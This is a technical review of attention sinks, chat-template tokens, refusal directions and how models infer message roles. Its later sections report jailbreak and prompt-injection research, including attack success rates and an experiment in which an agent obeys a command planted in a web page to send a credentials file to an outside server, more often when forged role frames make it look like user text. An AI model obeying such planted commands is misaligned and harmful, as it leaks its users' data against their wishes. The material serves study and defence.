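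In an ordinary softmax, lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because the common factor cancels. With the extra term it doesn't cancel, so a head can give almost no weight to any key when nothing in the context matches. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Evan Miller, who proposed adding a constant to the denominator in 2023. Miller's "off-by-one" softmax corresponds to $s = 0$, so a head with 100 keys needs scores well below zero to bring its total weight close to zero. If every score is −10, the weights add up to less than half a percent. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the constant with a learned $s$, reportedly for more stable training. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash also has a learned value of this kind in every head.

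In models with a built-in sink, the first token still acts as an attention sink, at least partly. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports first-token sinks and massive activations in gpt-oss, mainly in the middle layers. The sinks come and go from layer to layer, perhaps because gpt-oss alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to nearby tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial of the same built-in sink term in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. The term absorbed a lot of attention in some heads but did not completely remove the first-token sink, and the developers left it out of their final design.

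*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesizes that the model still uses the first token to add a constant to a head's output because the gpt-oss term has no value vector and so cannot do this. This fits the OpenCLIP result, where the substitute had a value vector, but fits less well with Gu and colleagues' experiment, where the extra value was zero and the sinks moved anyway. It may matter more that their extra key produced a score that depended on the query, whereas $s$ is the same for every token in every text. A head with only $s$ can output almost nothing by lowering all its other scores, but it cannot raise the sink's score for particular queries, as it can with the first token's key. Model size and training also differ, and no experiment here separates these explanations.

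Dropping normalisation altogether removes the sink more cleanly, at least on a toy problem. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a one-layer model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, did about as well as the softmax version while putting almost no weight on the first position.

### Gates that turn a head off

A gate gives the model more control than $s$ does. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $o_i$ by a factor computed from the hidden state $h_i$ of the attending token:

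$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W h_i)$$

$W$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Where the sigmoid is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing for that token, whatever its attention weights. Several designs were compared in models with 15 billion parameters (about 2.5 billion active per token), each trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

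| Gate | Attention on first token | Peak activation, mean over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| Separate for each head and coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| One factor per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 | 60.1 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| On the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 | 59.0 |
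| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1 |

The gate in the last row has the same inputs as the best one but can never close, and the sink stays almost as strong as without a gate. The ability to shut a head off for a particular token is therefore what replaces the sink, which agrees with the gating experiment by Sun and colleagues. Better prediction and weaker sinks are also partly separate, since the gate that cannot close improved perplexity by nearly half as much as the best gate while the sink remained. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the non-linear step that any gate adds between two matrix multiplications.

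They also write that gating the value vectors reduces massive activations but leaves the sink in place. Their figures are less clear-cut, because attention to the first token fell by more than a third. But a large sink remained even though peak activations dropped almost to the level reached with the best gate, which is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

Whether the sink does harm depends on the length of the text. In models trained on far more data and then extended to 32,000 tokens, the gated and ungated versions scored almost the same on a long-context benchmark at that length (79.8 and 79.5). When the position encoding was then rescaled to extend the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a sink pattern adapts poorly when the position encoding changes, but they give no theoretical explanation.

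### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

LLaDA and Dream are models that fill in blanks across a whole text. They start from a reply of only mask tokens and replace some of them with words at each denoising step. They have no causal mask, so no token is forced to attend only to itself, and the first position has no special status.

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models have sinks, but that many of the sinks move. In LLaDA, the strongest sink tended to fall on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens, and to drift right as the model filled in the text. In Dream, it often started at the rightmost mask token and moved left. MMaDA had fewer sinks, and they mostly stayed in place.

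Some of the detected sinks were chat-template tokens. In MMaDA, the marker that closes a role header made up 16% of the sinks, and a fragment of the word "assistant" from the template made up another 6.6%. In LLaDA, the marker that opens the header made up less than 1%. These counts come from only 30 generations per model. All three models had also been through instruction training, so we can't tell from these counts whether the markers became sinks before or after they acquired a role.

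Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved school mathematics problems. With one sink blocked, Dream's accuracy fell from 82% to 79% and LLaDA's from 76% to 75%. The paper's text gives the loss as under 1% for every model, which doesn't match the figure for Dream. Blocking ten sinks reduced LLaDA's accuracy to 55% and MMaDA's from 54% to 37%. Llama-3.1-8B, which generates text from left to right, fell from 85% to 2% with only one sink blocked. The team had to select Llama's sinks slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They suggest that a diffusion model has other routes for its attention and can postpone words whose predictions have become uncertain.

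Sinks that move may still have drawbacks. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors of sink tokens in LLaDA and found an average length of 2.4, against 7.6 for other tokens. Because the mask tokens that often serve as sinks keep disappearing, the researchers added a permanent sink token. Every token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it never takes in information from the text.

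Zhang and colleagues built their test models by converting Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, into a diffusion model. At 0.5 billion parameters, the extra token raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from 35.2 to 48.9, while a gate like Qiu and colleagues' raised it to 42.0. At 1.5 billion, the token raised the score from 59.5 to 61.3, while the gate lowered it to 52.9. A few benchmarks did not improve or got slightly worse with the token. In the middle layers, the token received a large share of all attention and had a much shorter value vector than the other tokens did. Zhang and colleagues did not report massive activations.

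The token worked about equally well at the end of the sequence and at the beginning, and adding more such tokens hardly helped. Forcing its value vector to zero in every layer left the HellaSwag score at 48.8. In this setting the model evidently benefits from having a position to attend to that adds nothing to the output, and the token's content, learned or otherwise, doesn't seem to matter.

### What the move implies about the old token

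If a function moves to a blank token and the model works as well as before, the function did not depend on what the old token meant. The evidence for this is good for idle attention, and the zero-value token is the clearest case. The gpt-oss results show that the move can be incomplete, in which case the inference covers only the part that moved.

*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) reports that registers in image models, though they start blank, come to contain systematic information. An image register can collect information because it can attend to the image patches, whereas the attention mask prevents Zhang and colleagues' sink token from attending to any other token. A role marker in the middle of a conversation is like the register in this respect, because it can attend to all the text before it.

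A reverse experiment shows that the first token's usual lack of content matters, since a token that varies with the input makes a weaker sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) fills the first token with information about the prompt while the model reads the prompt, and leaves the causal mask unchanged for all other tokens. In all five settings tested, with models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first token then received less attention and the prompt received more.

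The inference also doesn't cover a token's other functions. A role marker could absorb idle attention in most heads while a few others use it to identify the next words as coming from a tool. Moving the idle attention elsewhere would leave that second function intact, or even improve it if the marker had been losing content as the image patches did. Testing this would require measuring whether the model still distinguishes between speakers, which perplexity, image classification and multiple-choice exams don't measure.

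In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the role probes of Ye and colleagues to GPT-OSS-20B, which has the learned sink term and was also trained on the instruction hierarchy. These linear probes estimate the role the model appears to assign to each token. On ordinary tasks with no attack, the probes often failed to recognise tool outputs as tool text. A built-in sink is therefore not enough to give a model clear roles.

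Recognition improved greatly when Shilov and colleagues added gates that adjust each head's attention according to a trust label on every token. The surrounding software supplies the labels, so the improvement comes from role information outside the model, not from a better place for idle attention. They had no version of GPT-OSS-20B without the sink term, so it is unknown whether the term itself helps or hurts. Testing this would require two models that differ only in that term, trained on the same conversations and examined with the same probes.

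## The view that template tokens decide how a chat model behaves

A blank token can take over the idle attention that a marker receives, but it should not be able to perform the marker's other functions if post-training has taught the model to prepare its reply at the marker. This is the central claim of the view that template tokens decide how a chat model behaves.

The argument for this view starts with how chat models are trained. The same template tokens come before every reply, and developers train the model only on the replies that follow them. Training therefore favours a model that uses these tokens to gather the information each reply depends on, such as which task to perform, how much to write and whether to refuse.

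If template tokens decide how a chat model behaves, their hidden states should vary with the request even though the tokens stay the same, and changing only those states should change the reply. Other tokens in the same positions should influence the reply less, since otherwise position would explain the effect.

### What chat tuning adds at template tokens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the hidden states of two models with one shared list of features:

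$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

For each token, the crosscoder computes a strength $f_j$ for every feature, and on average only about 100 of the 73,728 features are active at once. Both sums use the same strengths, but the vectors $d_j$ differ between the models. If a feature's base vector is close to zero, the feature helps describe only the chat model. The team called a feature chat-only if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

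Earlier crosscoders penalised long vectors, which could push a base vector to zero even when the base model used the concept. With that penalty, the team found 3,176 chat-only features in a middle layer, most of them artefacts. With a revised version that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and doesn't penalise length, the team found 134, most of which passed a separate test of whether they were specific to the chat model.

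Of these 134 features, 40% (about 54) fired mainly on template tokens. This share is far higher than it would be if the features fired evenly across the text, because each message has only a handful of template tokens.

One of the features responds to requests for detail, and 93% of its activations fall on template tokens. Its strength was 82 when a user asked for a detailed apple cake recipe and 81 for a lengthy one, but 20 for a super short one and 0 for one sentence. Another feature becomes active after the model has refused something, with 97% of its activations on template tokens. For the features for rewriting requests and for jokes, the shares are 59% and 68%. The template tokens are identical in all these conversations, so the differences in activation must come from attention to the earlier text.

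Other chat-only features are less tied to the template. The feature for requests for harmful instructions has 27% of its activations on template tokens, and one for false statements by the user has 16%. When the team added the harmful-instructions feature to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model declined, citing safety precautions, and then described the process anyway. The feature does affect the reply, but the team added it throughout the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the template positions.

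A chat-only feature whose strength depends on how long a recipe the user wants is hard to explain by the base model's unfamiliarity with chat markers. The base model has hardly ever seen these tokens, so its states there could differ from the chat model's for that reason alone, and a crosscoder would record the difference as chat-only features. This could account for a feature that fires on every marker.

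### Restoring only the template positions

Minder and colleagues then measured how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on these positions. They ran the same conversations through both models as far as the middle layer and combined the results into a hybrid:

$$h_i^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{chat}} & \text{if token } i \text{ is a template token} \\ h_i^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

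They fed these states through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared its predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{hybrid}}(x)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{hybrid}}(x)}{p_{\text{chat}}(x)}$$

On 512 conversations, the divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over nine early tokens. With natural logarithms, 0.507 means that the hybrid gives the tokens it favours about 1.7 times the probability that the chat model gives them, as a geometric average. The team left out the first token of each response because the hybrid predicts it from the last template token, where the hybrid already has the chat model's state. Including it would have made the divergence look smaller.

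These numbers should be compared with a baseline run that uses base states at every position. Replacing everything the crosscoder had captured reduced the baseline divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the early tokens. Adding only the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features with the largest difference in vector length reduced the early divergence by 50%, while adding only the other half reduced it by 6%. Restoring the template positions worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half, or slightly better.

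The baseline for the early tokens must therefore have been about 1.0. The base and chat models differed more than three times as much on these tokens as over full responses, so the full-response baseline was about a third. By this rough estimate, the template positions account for half of the difference at the start of a reply but at most about 30% over the whole reply. This pattern fits the view well, since the start of a reply is where the model commits to answering, refusing or asking for more information. Minder and colleagues note that a "non-negligible" part of the difference remains.

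The crosscoder also misses a lot. A follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), reported that the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered about 60% of the gap over full responses, and that the part it failed to reconstruct recovered just as much. A simpler method, trained directly on the difference between the two models' states, recovered 88% and found many more chat-specific features. The 40% share thus describes a small set of features from a tool that captures only part of what chat tuning changed. The hybrid test avoids this weakness because it uses the models' real states instead of the crosscoder's reconstruction of them.

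The chat states at template tokens come from a chat model that has already processed the whole conversation through half of its layers. Restoring them gives the hybrid a summary of everything the chat model had computed by then, at any position. The baselines vary which features the team added, but not which positions they restored. Restoring the states at the same number of ordinary tokens, such as the last words of the user's message, would show whether the template positions are special.

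### How refusal depends on the template region

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared token positions for one kind of decision, how safety-trained models come to refuse harmful requests. They argued that these models rely too heavily on the template region, a weakness they call template-anchored safety alignment. They tested six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length, so that length could not explain a difference.

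They began with attention. For each head, they added up the attention that the last position $T$ places on a region $R$, averaged this over the requests, and subtracted the harmless figure from the harmful one:

$$\delta_R = \Big\langle \sum_{j \in R} a_{Tj} \Big\rangle_{\text{harmful}} - \Big\langle \sum_{j \in R} a_{Tj} \Big\rangle_{\text{harmless}}$$

In all six models, more heads had large increases than large decreases in attention to the template region, while the reverse was true for the user's instruction. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended mostly to the word "tea" when the request was harmless and to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

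On its own, this is weak evidence, because these heads might merely be using the template tokens as sinks. To rule that out, one has to change what the template tokens contribute. A head's output at the last position splits into two sums, leaving aside the tokens before the user's message, whose states can't depend on it:

$$o_T = \sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} a_{Tj}\, v_j \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{template}} a_{Tj}\, v_j$$

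Leong and colleagues replaced the value vectors in one of these sums with those from the harmless partner and left the other sum unchanged. They then measured how far the model had moved towards complying, using a linear probe on the final hidden state because generating and judging a full response for every head would have taken too long. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average accuracy of 98.7%. They ranked the heads by their effect when both regions were patched, then patched one region at a time in more and more heads, starting with the highest-ranked.

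Patching the template region in only a few heads changed the measure substantially. Patching the instruction had little effect, and in most of the models its effect remained much smaller even with many heads patched. The instruction usually contains many more tokens than the template region, so the number of positions changed doesn't explain the difference. The large effect of patching the template also rules out the idle-attention explanation for the heads that matter, because swapping near-zero value vectors would have changed almost nothing.

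The same team tracked the harmfulness signal across the template region of Llama 3 8B while the model processed known jailbreaks. When a jailbreak failed, the signal started low at the last few template tokens but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an undisguised harmful request. When a jailbreak succeeded, the signal rose only modestly and was lower at every template position. This fits the idea that processing at these tokens determines whether the model refuses, but a correlation can't establish it.

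### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Leong and colleagues computed their probe's direction by subtracting the average state for harmful prompts from the average for harmless ones. Aligned models refuse most plain harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the probe's signal mixes whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared two token positions, both of which can attend to the entire request. At the last token of the user's instruction, these mismatched requests grouped with others of the same harmfulness, whether the model accepted or refused them. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused,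 so accepted harmful requests grouped with accepted harmless ones. Among the neighbouring positions they examined, only the end of the instruction showed the grouping by harmfulness.

A second experiment tested whether the two directions have different effects. After a harmless request, the team asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of the request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", although adding it in ordinary conversation made the model refuse. A commenter on the team's summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may represent producing refusal words rather than the concept of declining.

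Leong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that interfering with the template region can weaken refusals without any change to the harmful request, which is causal evidence that refusal depends on these tokens. But the grouping results support a narrower version of the view. The model appears to recognise harm by the end of the user's words, and to turn that recognition into a response at the template tokens. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. Further training that teaches a model to accept harmful requests also barely changes its internal assessment of harm.

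In an exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, directions taken from late in pretraining could steer the finished chat model only modestly, whereas directions from any stage of post-training worked much better. This may be because the model learns a notion of harm in pretraining and chat tuning then links it to the reply. According to the post, such directions can also pick up superficial cues in the wording.

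*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) extended the comparison to attacks that spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, harmful and benign conversations became easier to distinguish by their hidden states as the exchange went on. The directions that separated harmful from benign conversations had little in common with those that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The attacks therefore don't seem to work by hiding the harm from the model.

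Their evidence on location is less clear. The abstract places the harmfulness signal at the token that ends the user's turn, but according to the methods section, they measured it one token earlier, at the end of the message. For the outcome of an attack, they used the token that ends the turn, which is at the beginning of the template region, not its end. Their study supports the separation of harm from refusal but provides little evidence about which template token matters.

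### Using the signal during the reply

If a model decides whether to refuse only before it starts to write, nothing later checks for a mistake. Leong and colleagues tried to add a later check by carrying the template signal into the reply. They found that probes built on template tokens in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B still distinguished harmful from harmless replies with high accuracy over the first 50 tokens.

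Their repair applies such a probe at every token that the model generates. With $d$ as the harmfulness direction, $\lambda$ as a threshold and $\alpha$ as a strength, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d \quad \text{if } h \cdot d > \lambda$$

When a state looks harmful, the rule makes it look more harmful, which triggers the model's own tendency to refuse. The team tested the rule against three published attacks: AIM, a hand-written prompt; AmpleGCG, which generates text to append to a request; and PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

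| Model | Attack | Success without repair | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The repair does not change the model's weights, and Leong and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. The table covers only attacks, but a rule that pushes states towards refusal could also make a model refuse harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) instead uses fine-tuning to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions at both prompt and response positions.

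The repair's success qualifies the view that motivated it. A direction learned at template tokens also works at ordinary words in the reply, so the model can represent harm or an impending refusal outside the template. However, the model normally seems to use that information mainly at the template tokens.

### Whether any last position would do

The main objection to this view is that a causal model must gather information at its last positions, whatever tokens are there. Only those positions can attend to the complete request, and the reply starts from the last one. On this account, researchers would find the same thing if the template ended in five commas. Punctuation may well store context too, even in models without a chat template.

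The patching results answer part of the objection. Leong and colleagues didn't patch the last position, because changing its state would have directly altered the probe's reading. In Llama 3, that leaves four template tokens before it. The last word of the instruction can also attend to the whole request, so the information could have reached the final token from that word. It came mainly from the template tokens, though the causal mask doesn't require this.

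The patching replaces the instruction's value vectors and leaves the template's unchanged, so it blocks only the direct path from the instruction to the last token. The template tokens still carry information they had already collected from the original instruction. The small effect of the instruction region therefore means that the influence of the user's words passes through the tokens in between, not that those words matter little. The patching doesn't show why the model takes this route. Neutral words in the same place might have served as well, and testing this would require changing the tokens while keeping their position.

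Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, came close to doing this. They took benign and harmful conversations, paused each reply every 25 tokens and inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden states to tell whether the conversation was harmful. In models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, among others, the probe was more than 99.5% accurate on the inserted tokens, and consistently less accurate on the last word the model had written.

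The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B also varied the inserted token. A newline gave a much weaker signal than any template token, while the word "assistant" often gave the best signal, sometimes better than the last token of the full marker. The newline followed the same text and occupied the same position as a single inserted template token, so position alone can't explain the difference, and the simple form of the objection fails for this signal.

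A probe can't show that the model uses this signal, but Zhang and colleagues also let the models continue from the inserted tokens. When a reply by Gemma 2 9B already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, the model went on to refuse in at most 1.3% of cases on any of four test sets without the insertion, and in 79% to 94% with it. Asking the model whether its response had been harmful led it to reject the text in 95% to 99% of cases, so template tokens aren't the only way to elicit the judgement. But they elicit it without a question, which fits a learned habit of deciding at the start of a turn whether to refuse.

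Some of the results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and benign conversations were still entangled immediately after the prompt, and became separable at inserted template tokens only as the reply grew. Leong and colleagues could tell the two apart almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. The data probably explain much of this difference, since Leong and colleagues used plain harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues included jailbreaks written to look innocent. Still, the template region before a reply isn't always where a model detects harm, and when a request is disguised, the clearest evidence may be in the model's own answer.

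The newline comparison shows that template tokens hold a clearer signal, but not why. The reason could be the learned vector of a reserved marker or the familiar wording, though the strong result for the ordinary word "assistant" suggests that a reserved token isn't essential. The comparison also didn't use patching, so it doesn't rule out that a newline could pass on a decision.

A bigger gap is that these experiments vary what the user asks or what the model has written, but none changes the speaker while keeping the words the same. They are good evidence that chat models use the template tokens to turn a request into the opening of a reply, at least for refusal. But the template region comes after the whole conversation, so it can pick up a command from a fetched email as easily as one from the user. Whether the model follows that command depends on whether the hidden states of the email's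 words already mark them as a tool's output.

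## The view that models infer roles from style and not from tags

A model processes a fetched email through many layers before it starts its reply, so the email's hidden states could already encode that the text came from a tool. Ye and colleagues developed a way to check this and found that the hidden states do reflect a role, but this role depends mostly on the text's style and only weakly on the role markers around it, which they call tags.

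### Recognising the role or recognising the attack

A model may resist a command planted in an email because it represents the email as a tool's output (role perception) or because the command resembles attacks from its training (attack memorisation). Only role perception should also work against new kinds of attack.

Ye and colleagues take this distinction from *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which points out that the usual tests cannot distinguish the two. In those tests, as in training, the attack always appears in the untrusted role, so a model can do well by spotting attacks without using the role.

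Wang and colleagues therefore varied where the attack appeared. Their system message gave the model an ability, such as offering legal advice, and listed conditions for refusing, and the user then made a request that met those conditions. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints either to the user's message, where it has no authority over the developer's rules, or to the system message, where it comes from the developer.

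GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy, the rates rose to 99.8% and 99.2%, so training intended to teach the hierarchy had almost removed the difference between the roles. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to a pattern wherever it appeared. But a general rise in refusals would produce the same results, and Wallace and colleagues also reported that side effect.

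A second experiment avoids that problem because its training data contained no attacks. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be read either as input for the system's task or as an instruction. In one example, the task in the system message is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user writes "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply is "Hypothetical".

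After fine-tuning, the model resisted 90% of the attacks in one test set, up from 10%. But when the team swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output stayed largely the same. It had learned to carry out certain types of task regardless of which role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance on another test set from 33% to 96%, so this shortcut had caused many of the failures.

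As Ye and colleagues point out, the swap experiment can't show why a model's output doesn't change. The model may have failed to represent the new role, or it may have represented the role correctly but not used it. Telling these apart requires a measurement inside the model.

### How a role probe works

A linear probe trained on ordinary conversations to predict each token's role could identify user text by detecting questions rather than markers, because markers and style coincide in those conversations. If it later classified a question in a web page as user text, the result would reflect the probe's training data and would not show how the model treats markers.

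Ye and colleagues removed this confound by keeping the text the same and changing only the marker:

1. They sampled 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two large collections of text for pretraining. None of the passages came from chat data.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside the markers of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens, for each model.
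3. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded the hidden states of the passage's tokens, leaving out the marker tokens.
4. For each layer they examined, they trained one linear classifier to predict the role from a single token's hidden state.

The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression, which turns a hidden state $h_t$ into one probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

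For each role $r$, the classifier learns a vector $w_r$ and a number $b_r$. "CoTness", from "chain of thought", is the probability that the classifier assigns to the reasoning role, so the model appears to represent a token with high CoTness as its own reasoning. "Userness", "Toolness", "Assistantness" and "Systemness" are the corresponding scores for the other roles. A token's scores add up to one.

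A word such as "barbecue" is identical in all five copies of a passage, so its hidden state can differ between them only because attention has carried information from the opening marker. The probe therefore learns to detect the marker's effect on the hidden states of the words after it.

In real chat templates, Ye and colleagues counted every token required to open or close a role as part of the marker, including role names and line breaks. Some models place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final answer always follows a finished block of reasoning. A probe could then identify assistant text by its distance from the reasoning marker. To prevent this, the team filled the block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the passages in other roles to keep their positions comparable.

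The team used a probe only if it was accurate on new web passages and identified the roles in real, correctly marked conversations. Its training had included no such conversations.

The method assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their less technical account, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), adds that user and assistant text separated clearly in every model they tested, but reasoning did so less often. All the roles separated unusually well in gpt-oss-20b, their main test model, which makes it a favourable case for the method.

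### When style and markers disagree

Ye and colleagues first used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, containing two user questions and the model's reasoning and answer for each. They tested it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside a single pair of user markers. The table gives the average score for the role in which each piece of text was originally written.

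| Original text | Score | Correct markers | No markers | All inside user markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct markers, the user's questions averaged only 3% CoTness and the answers 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. Surprisingly, removing the markers barely changed these scores. The probe had learned only the effect of markers, so if style and markers had separate effects inside the model, the scores should have become uninformative without the markers.

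Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate features for "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Tags and style both push the hidden state in the same direction, or at least overlapping ones. When the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. Reasoning text inside user markers still scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

One conversation with one model is thin evidence, so the team repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. They took real user messages from two public datasets and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's usual style. They then placed whole conversations inside tool markers, which creates the same conflict as a planted command in a web page. These are the middle-layer scores for the user's messages:

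| Model | Userness in user markers | Toolness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Toolness in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the third column of figures stayed between 76% and 88%, though it would be close to zero if the markers determined the role. The assistant's replies were even less affected, keeping 85% to 98% Assistantness inside tool markers. The result held across the layers of all four models, so the markers don't seem to determine the role in later layers either. Distance from the marker is also unlikely to explain the result, because the probes had learned to detect a marker's effect in passages of 1,024 tokens.

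The same table shows that the markers had some effect. In gpt-oss-120b, Userness was about 23 times Toolness under user markers but only 8 times under tool markers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio fell from about 20 to 4. These are ratios of averages and therefore rough, but in both models the marker moved the scores in the right direction, though not enough to outweigh the style. Ye and colleagues sometimes write that the model ignores the tag, which overstates their result.

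Cues other than style also compete with the markers. A statement about who wrote a text can change its score, and in gpt-oss-20b, Systemness is lower for text that appears later in the input. The broader claim is that models infer roles from any cue that went with a role in training, including many that an attacker can forge. Ye and colleagues tested this on models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

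### From role scores to obedience

A model could represent a planted command as user text and still refuse it, so Ye and colleagues tested whether the scores predict what a model does. They gave gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and a folder with a hidden file of simulated credentials, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send the file to an outside server.

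In every trial, the team placed the same planted command inside a short frame drawn from a set of 212. Some frames stated in plain words whose text it was, some imitated or slightly altered the role headers of other chat models, and 30 controls gave no information about the role. The team measured Userness only on the command's tokens, so the frame could affect the score only by changing how the model represented the command.

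Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the frames in the top 5% by Userness score. Over 1,000 trials, the rate at which the agent carried out the planted command rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest.

One possible explanation is that frames naming the user are simply more persuasive and also happen to raise Userness. The team checked this with a regression that included both the score and the role each frame declared:

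$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent obeys and $U$ is the Userness of the command, from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ and $D_{\text{tool}}$ are 1 if the frame declares that role and 0 otherwise. Raising $U$ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the odds of obedience by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, if the declared role stays the same. Declaring the user role multiplies them by only about 2.3 if $U$ stays the same. Userness therefore helps predict obedience even when the declared role is known, although the regression can't rule out every other difference between frames as an explanation.

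It also can't show that changing the direction the probe reads would change the model's behaviour. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results in a small replication but left the causal question open. One of the paper's authors replied that the causal claim is about role confusion itself, which the probe only measures, and that the evidence for that claim is the varied frames.

Tests with text that imitates the model's own reasoning showed the same pattern, with attack success rising from 9% in the lowest band of CoTness to 90% in the highest. Role scores also partly predicted the outcome of ordinary conflicts between instructions. In 160 prompts where the system and the user asked for incompatible things, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. AUC, also called AUROC,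 is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

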